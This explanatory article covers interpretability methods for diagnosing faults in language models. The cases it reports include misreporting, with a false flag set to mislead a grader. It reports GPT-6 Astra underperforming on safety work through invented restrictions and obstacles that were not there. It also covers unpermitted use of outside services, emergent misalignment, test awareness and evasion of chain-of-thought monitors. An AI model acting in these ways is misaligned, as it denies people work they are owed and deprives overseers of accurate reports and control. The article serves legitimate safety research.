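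The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and later used that answer instead of the tool's. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular completion and links the features. A feature for "ends with 91" was active across the original problem, and another for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the first influenced it more. This supports the claim that the model used its own earlier calculation. It doesn't settle whether the model was being deceptive. Any judgment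 about that still depends on where certain words appeared in the autoencoder's descriptions.

A black-box test could also have addressed the first part. An engineer could substitute a problem too hard for the model to solve while reading and see whether the model repeats the tool's wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no change to the model as a result of this case. They present it as an example of a workflow in which the autoencoder suggests a hypothesis and a more resource-intensive method tests it.

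In another case, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, when its written calculations consistently came to 24. The team called this "answer thrashing". Before using the autoencoder to investigate, they already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with incorrect answers, and the tool supported this. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the model had memorised this problem with a wrong answer during training, and that answer conflicted with its calculation.

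### Guessing the cause without the tool

Karvonen and colleagues asked whether the tool had been necessary for the other guesses too. For four of the published cases, they described the behaviour without giving its cause. The fourth case was the rhyming couplet about a rabbit, where the model had planned a rhyme before starting the line. They gave each description to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked for the five most likely explanations. They repeated this ten times per model, and a judge model recorded the position of the first explanation that matched the published one.

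| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess right | Opus 4.1: right within three | Opus 4.5: first guess right | Opus 4.5: right within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignored tool result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planned rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

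The right cause was among the first three guesses in 74 of the 80 samples, and in at least 60% of samples for each model in every case. Both models' training data predates the paper, so they could not have learned the answers from it. Karvonen designed and ran the test. His three co-authors had all worked on the autoencoder, so the team is unlikely to have set out to make it look bad.

The test has a weakness, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and could have hinted at them without stating them. An engineer still investigating a fault may also not know yet which details to describe. Still, asking a language model for a list of explanations takes a minute and costs almost nothing, so any team should do it before training an autoencoder. The main training of an autoencoder for Gemma 3, a model much smaller than the leading commercial ones, took Fraser-Taliente and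 colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could nearly always produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses, but the engineer would still have to find out which guess is right. In their main experiment, which used CHIVE, reading activations didn't help with that, at least for causes that lie in the prompt.

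Their objection applies to explaining a behaviour that someone has already noticed. They accept that generating hypotheses is useful when an engineer scans many transcripts for odd descriptions, or wants ideas about what fine-tuning has done to a model. In those cases nobody has seen a fault yet, so there is nothing to describe to Opus. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a related point about the Russian replies. They find it hard to imagine what they could have asked an activation oracle to learn how early the model represented the user as Russian. Asking directly whether the user seemed Russian could have suggested the answer.

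Scanning is also the task for which the autoencoder's compute demands are the biggest problem. At about 500 tokens per description, sampling 50 activations from each of 10,000 transcripts would produce about 250 million tokens for another model to sort through. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to cover every token of a production training run with the autoencoder, and suggest that SAEs or probes might be able to. It would make sense to scan with a tool that needs less compute and use the autoencoder only on the few transcripts that look strange.

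### Motives that never reach the page

During Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a training task that prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway. It also set a variable called `No_macro_used` to `True` at the top of its script. The autoencoder's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model never mentioned a grader in anything it wrote.

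Anyone reading the script could have seen both the macro and the false claim, and a few lines of code could have rejected every script that contained a macro. The tool added a possible explanation for the behavior, which might affect the fix. Clearer wording might help if the model had forgotten the instruction, but the grader would need improving if the model was writing to score well. Karvonen and colleagues note, however, that auditors already suspect reasoning about rewards when they begin, so a tool that finds it is confirming that suspicion.

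Nobody can check the motive in that transcript. The closest test is the experiment on Opus 4.6 in which changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions led to more odd numbers. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not readily reproduce the underlying behaviour through Anthropic's public interface, so the experiment only modestly supports the interpretation of Mythos Preview.

The team had more evidence when it studied whether Opus 4.6 recognises tests. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with real users, which limits how far anyone can trust a safety test. The team took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as test-aware if the autoencoder's description of any of them referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never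 mentioned a test in its own words. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and below 1% on real conversations.

The model's actual belief can't be observed, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. They steered the model towards and away from recognising tests, and the measure rose and fell accordingly. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

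These checks make it reasonable to use the measure to compare evaluations, but 26% still isn't an estimate of how often the model believes it is in a test, because the figure depends on how many tokens the team samples. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in its written reasoning. On a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the written reasoning mentioned a test more often than the autoencoder's descriptions did. Even tokens right beside such a remark had descriptions with no sign of this awareness.

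Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take far fewer resources. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the autoencoder because a model that rereads the whole conversation may work out something it had not recognised at the time, and it may not answer honestly. Both are good reasons in principle, but they don't show that the autoencoder gives the better answer. Anthropic's researchers plan to use the autoencoder for this purpose in future audits, which changes how they test models, though not the models themselves.

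### The misaligned persona

OpenAI's best-known case began when other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security holes and the model started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. After 6,000 examples of bad car advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

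The researchers partly planted this fault by choosing the bad data. But the data contained only bad car advice, and nobody had set out to teach the model to recommend robbery. The question was why training on such narrow data had changed the model's behavior so broadly.

The team at OpenAI applied an SAE with 2.1 million features to the model before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their average activation on 44 test questions had risen, and kept the top 1,000. They steered the original model with each of these and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent. The strongest was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the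 misaligned models made them less malicious. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) notes that subtraction removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained with insecure code, but not from the one trained with bad legal advice.

The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens its imitation of villains, because villains are more likely to give such advice, and the model then imitates their other habits too.

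Researchers outside OpenAI have found much the same pattern in four open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report that the harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62% and returned misaligned models nearly to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. The evidence for the explanation therefore isn't limited to OpenAI's model and its private SAE.

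OpenAI recommends repairing the model with further fine-tuning, which doesn't use the feature. Wang and colleagues took the model they had damaged with insecure code and reduced its misalignment score to 0.1% by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of training steps. On a wider range of tests, the rates of some bad behaviours had not quite returned to normal even after longer training. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

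An engineer who knew that the fine-tuning data was bad could have tried good data without training an SAE. Reading the chain of thought was also an easier way to find the explanation, at least for models that reason in writing. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of OpenAI's o3-mini for insecure code, the model's chain of thought sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". The team, which tried both SAEs and simpler methods of analysing activations, says SAEs let it make progress faster, but it did not measure the difference.

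The feature might be more valuable as a warning. The team mixed correct and incorrect examples in varying proportions and fine-tuned a model on each mixture. The feature became noticeably more active when just 5% of the data was incorrect. At that level the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test, and they began to fail it only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the misalignment test but showed more deception on other tests.

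A developer who monitored the feature could therefore have caught contaminated data that the standard test missed. But the team already knew which feature to watch from its work with plainly misaligned models. The team acknowledges that this was a fairly easy audit, because someone had already discovered the behaviour, a set of questions reliably produced it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. When the team compared activations on the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions, the main persona features still ranked among the 100 that had risen most, but a developer would have had to recognise them as the worrying ones.

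OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that had become weaker. The feature that had weakened most was normally active at the marker that opens every assistant reply and on neutral explanatory text. Restoring this "assistant persona" feature brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the damaged models, which makes it a serious alternative to retraining. But coherent answers aren't necessarily good ones, and since the feature pushes the model towards practical advice, a team would want to know how it affects the model's response to a request for a poem.

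### One feature and two faults

The persona study's method needs a model without the fault to compare with the faulty one, and the features that change most between the two don't necessarily cause the fault. To avoid both problems, Dupre la Tour and Mossing developed an attribution method that compares good and bad completions from a single model.

The developers tested the attribution method on two faults. They collected 35 pairs of completions for the first, emergent misalignment in a model trained on inaccurate health information. They collected 148 pairs for the second, a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In each case they steered the model with each of the 100 features with the highest attribution, and used GPT-5 to grade the misaligned completions. They found more features that could increase or reduce the fault in this group than among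 the 100 features whose activation differed most between the faulty model and a healthy one.

The same feature ranked first for both misalignment and undesirable validation. It was associated with words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and heated political arguments activated it most. Steering a healthy model with this "provocative" feature increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested.

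Few people would have guessed that flattering agreement and malicious advice had this in common, so the finding is a better candidate than Anthropic's cases for a discovery made with a tool. Its implications for repair are less clear. The two percentages come from adding the feature to a healthy model, which shows that it can produce both faults. To show that it also sustains them, the researchers would need to report how much each fault recedes when they suppress this particular feature in the faulty models. They also compared attribution only with another white-box method, so it remains unknown whether a language model given the 148 pairs of completions would have noticed a shared provocative tone.

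### A fault without a diagnosis

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra doing poor work on safety research, and that it had failed to establish the cause. The model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which quotes OpenAI's account at length. OpenAI's automated monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment, and in most of the affected sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do less.

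The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, describes how OpenAI investigated unusual behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. Staff prepared pairs of programming tasks with identical technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like capabilities work. Astra completed 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the other, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference. This counterfactual test established that the framing affected Astra's performance.

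The researchers then removed certain runs and calculated the gap again.

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt evidently goes along with the poor work but may not cause it, since the tasks that raise doubts could differ from the rest in other ways. In a further test, telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which supports the idea that the model is overcautious.

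OpenAI next looked at the model's training and found that the gap had grown from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One of the graders used at that stage rated covert underperformance more favourably than open refusal or full effort, but the researchers couldn't establish that this grader was responsible. They also found a fine-tuning dataset that made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. When they subtracted the weight changes associated with that dataset from the finished model, the gap disappeared. However, other experiments did not show that the dataset alone could explain the fault, and subtracting weights isn't part of normal training.

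OpenAI measured the symptom precisely, identified two possible causes and removed the gap with an edit, but did not establish the cause. Similarly, Aghzal and colleagues steered their web agent away from invented page elements but could not explain why it invented them.

None of the methods IT之家 lists involves reading activations, so the case isn't a recorded failure of white-box tools, and they might be worth trying on a fault like this. OpenAI found no evidence in the written reasoning that Astra was underperforming strategically, but could not rule out motives that the model hadn't written down. An autoencoder or a probe could at least offer evidence about those. The fault is also a poor fit for the guessing test, because the obvious guess (too much caution) was easy to make but didn't lead the researchers to the cause in training.

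### Effects on training and releases

The case of the Russian replies comes closest to showing that examining a model's internals changed how a laboratory trains its models, since a team that finds malformed data will presumably remove it. But the published accounts end with the discovery. OpenAI's persona study ends with a proposal for an "early warning system" during training. It also recommends checking data carefully near the end of training, which is sensible with or without SAEs.

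The clearest recent decision about a release was based on the model's behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI cancelled an October 2026 release after tests found problems with deception. The model was less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done, and it sometimes continued with a task or used outside services without the user's permission. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause after cancelling the release. A company can reasonably hold back a model because of how it behaves, and needs to know the cause only when it wants to fix the next version.

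Developers use evidence from a model's internals more cautiously in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests. Karvonen and colleagues note that the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 describe using interpretability tools for questions that no other method can answer, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust them. Such evidence may well influence the people who approve a release, but a reader can't tell whether it changed any decision.

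OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade monitors that read their chain of thought, mainly when researchers instructed them to. The company concludes that it needs auditing techniques beyond reading the written reasoning. It seems to want more from interpretability tools than it has gotten so far.

### Which cases reach print

Developers choose which investigations to publish, and a case with a confirmed cause makes a better story than an inconclusive one. Suppose a team uses an autoencoder to investigate 40 puzzling behaviours. It suggests the true cause in 4 cases, a false one in 6 and nothing useful in the other 30. If the team publishes only the 4 successes, the tool appears to work every time, though it helped in only one case in ten and most of the causes it suggested were false. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown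 because neither laboratory has published how many investigations it ran.

The people who write the case reports have usually built the tool as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their case reports are meant to familiarise readers with the autoencoder's output, and they report some misses, such as the blackmail test. A successful investigation is also likely to have more influence than an equally informative failure. In a talk published as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, names Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the cases that shaped his team's change of direction.

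Selection also affects the guessing test, where it may work against the tools. A team can publish a clear-cut case only if it can confirm the cause, and simple causes are easier to confirm and probably easier for Opus to guess. If a tool pointed to a strange cause that nobody verified, the case would be missing from the four that Karvonen and colleagues used.

A laboratory could remove much of this uncertainty by logging its debugging investigations. Before using a white-box tool, the engineer would write down their own and a language model's best guesses about the cause. They would then record what the tool added, which explanation held up in testing, what the team changed and how many hours each step took. Publishing the totals, including failed investigations, would show far more about the tools' value than another successful case.
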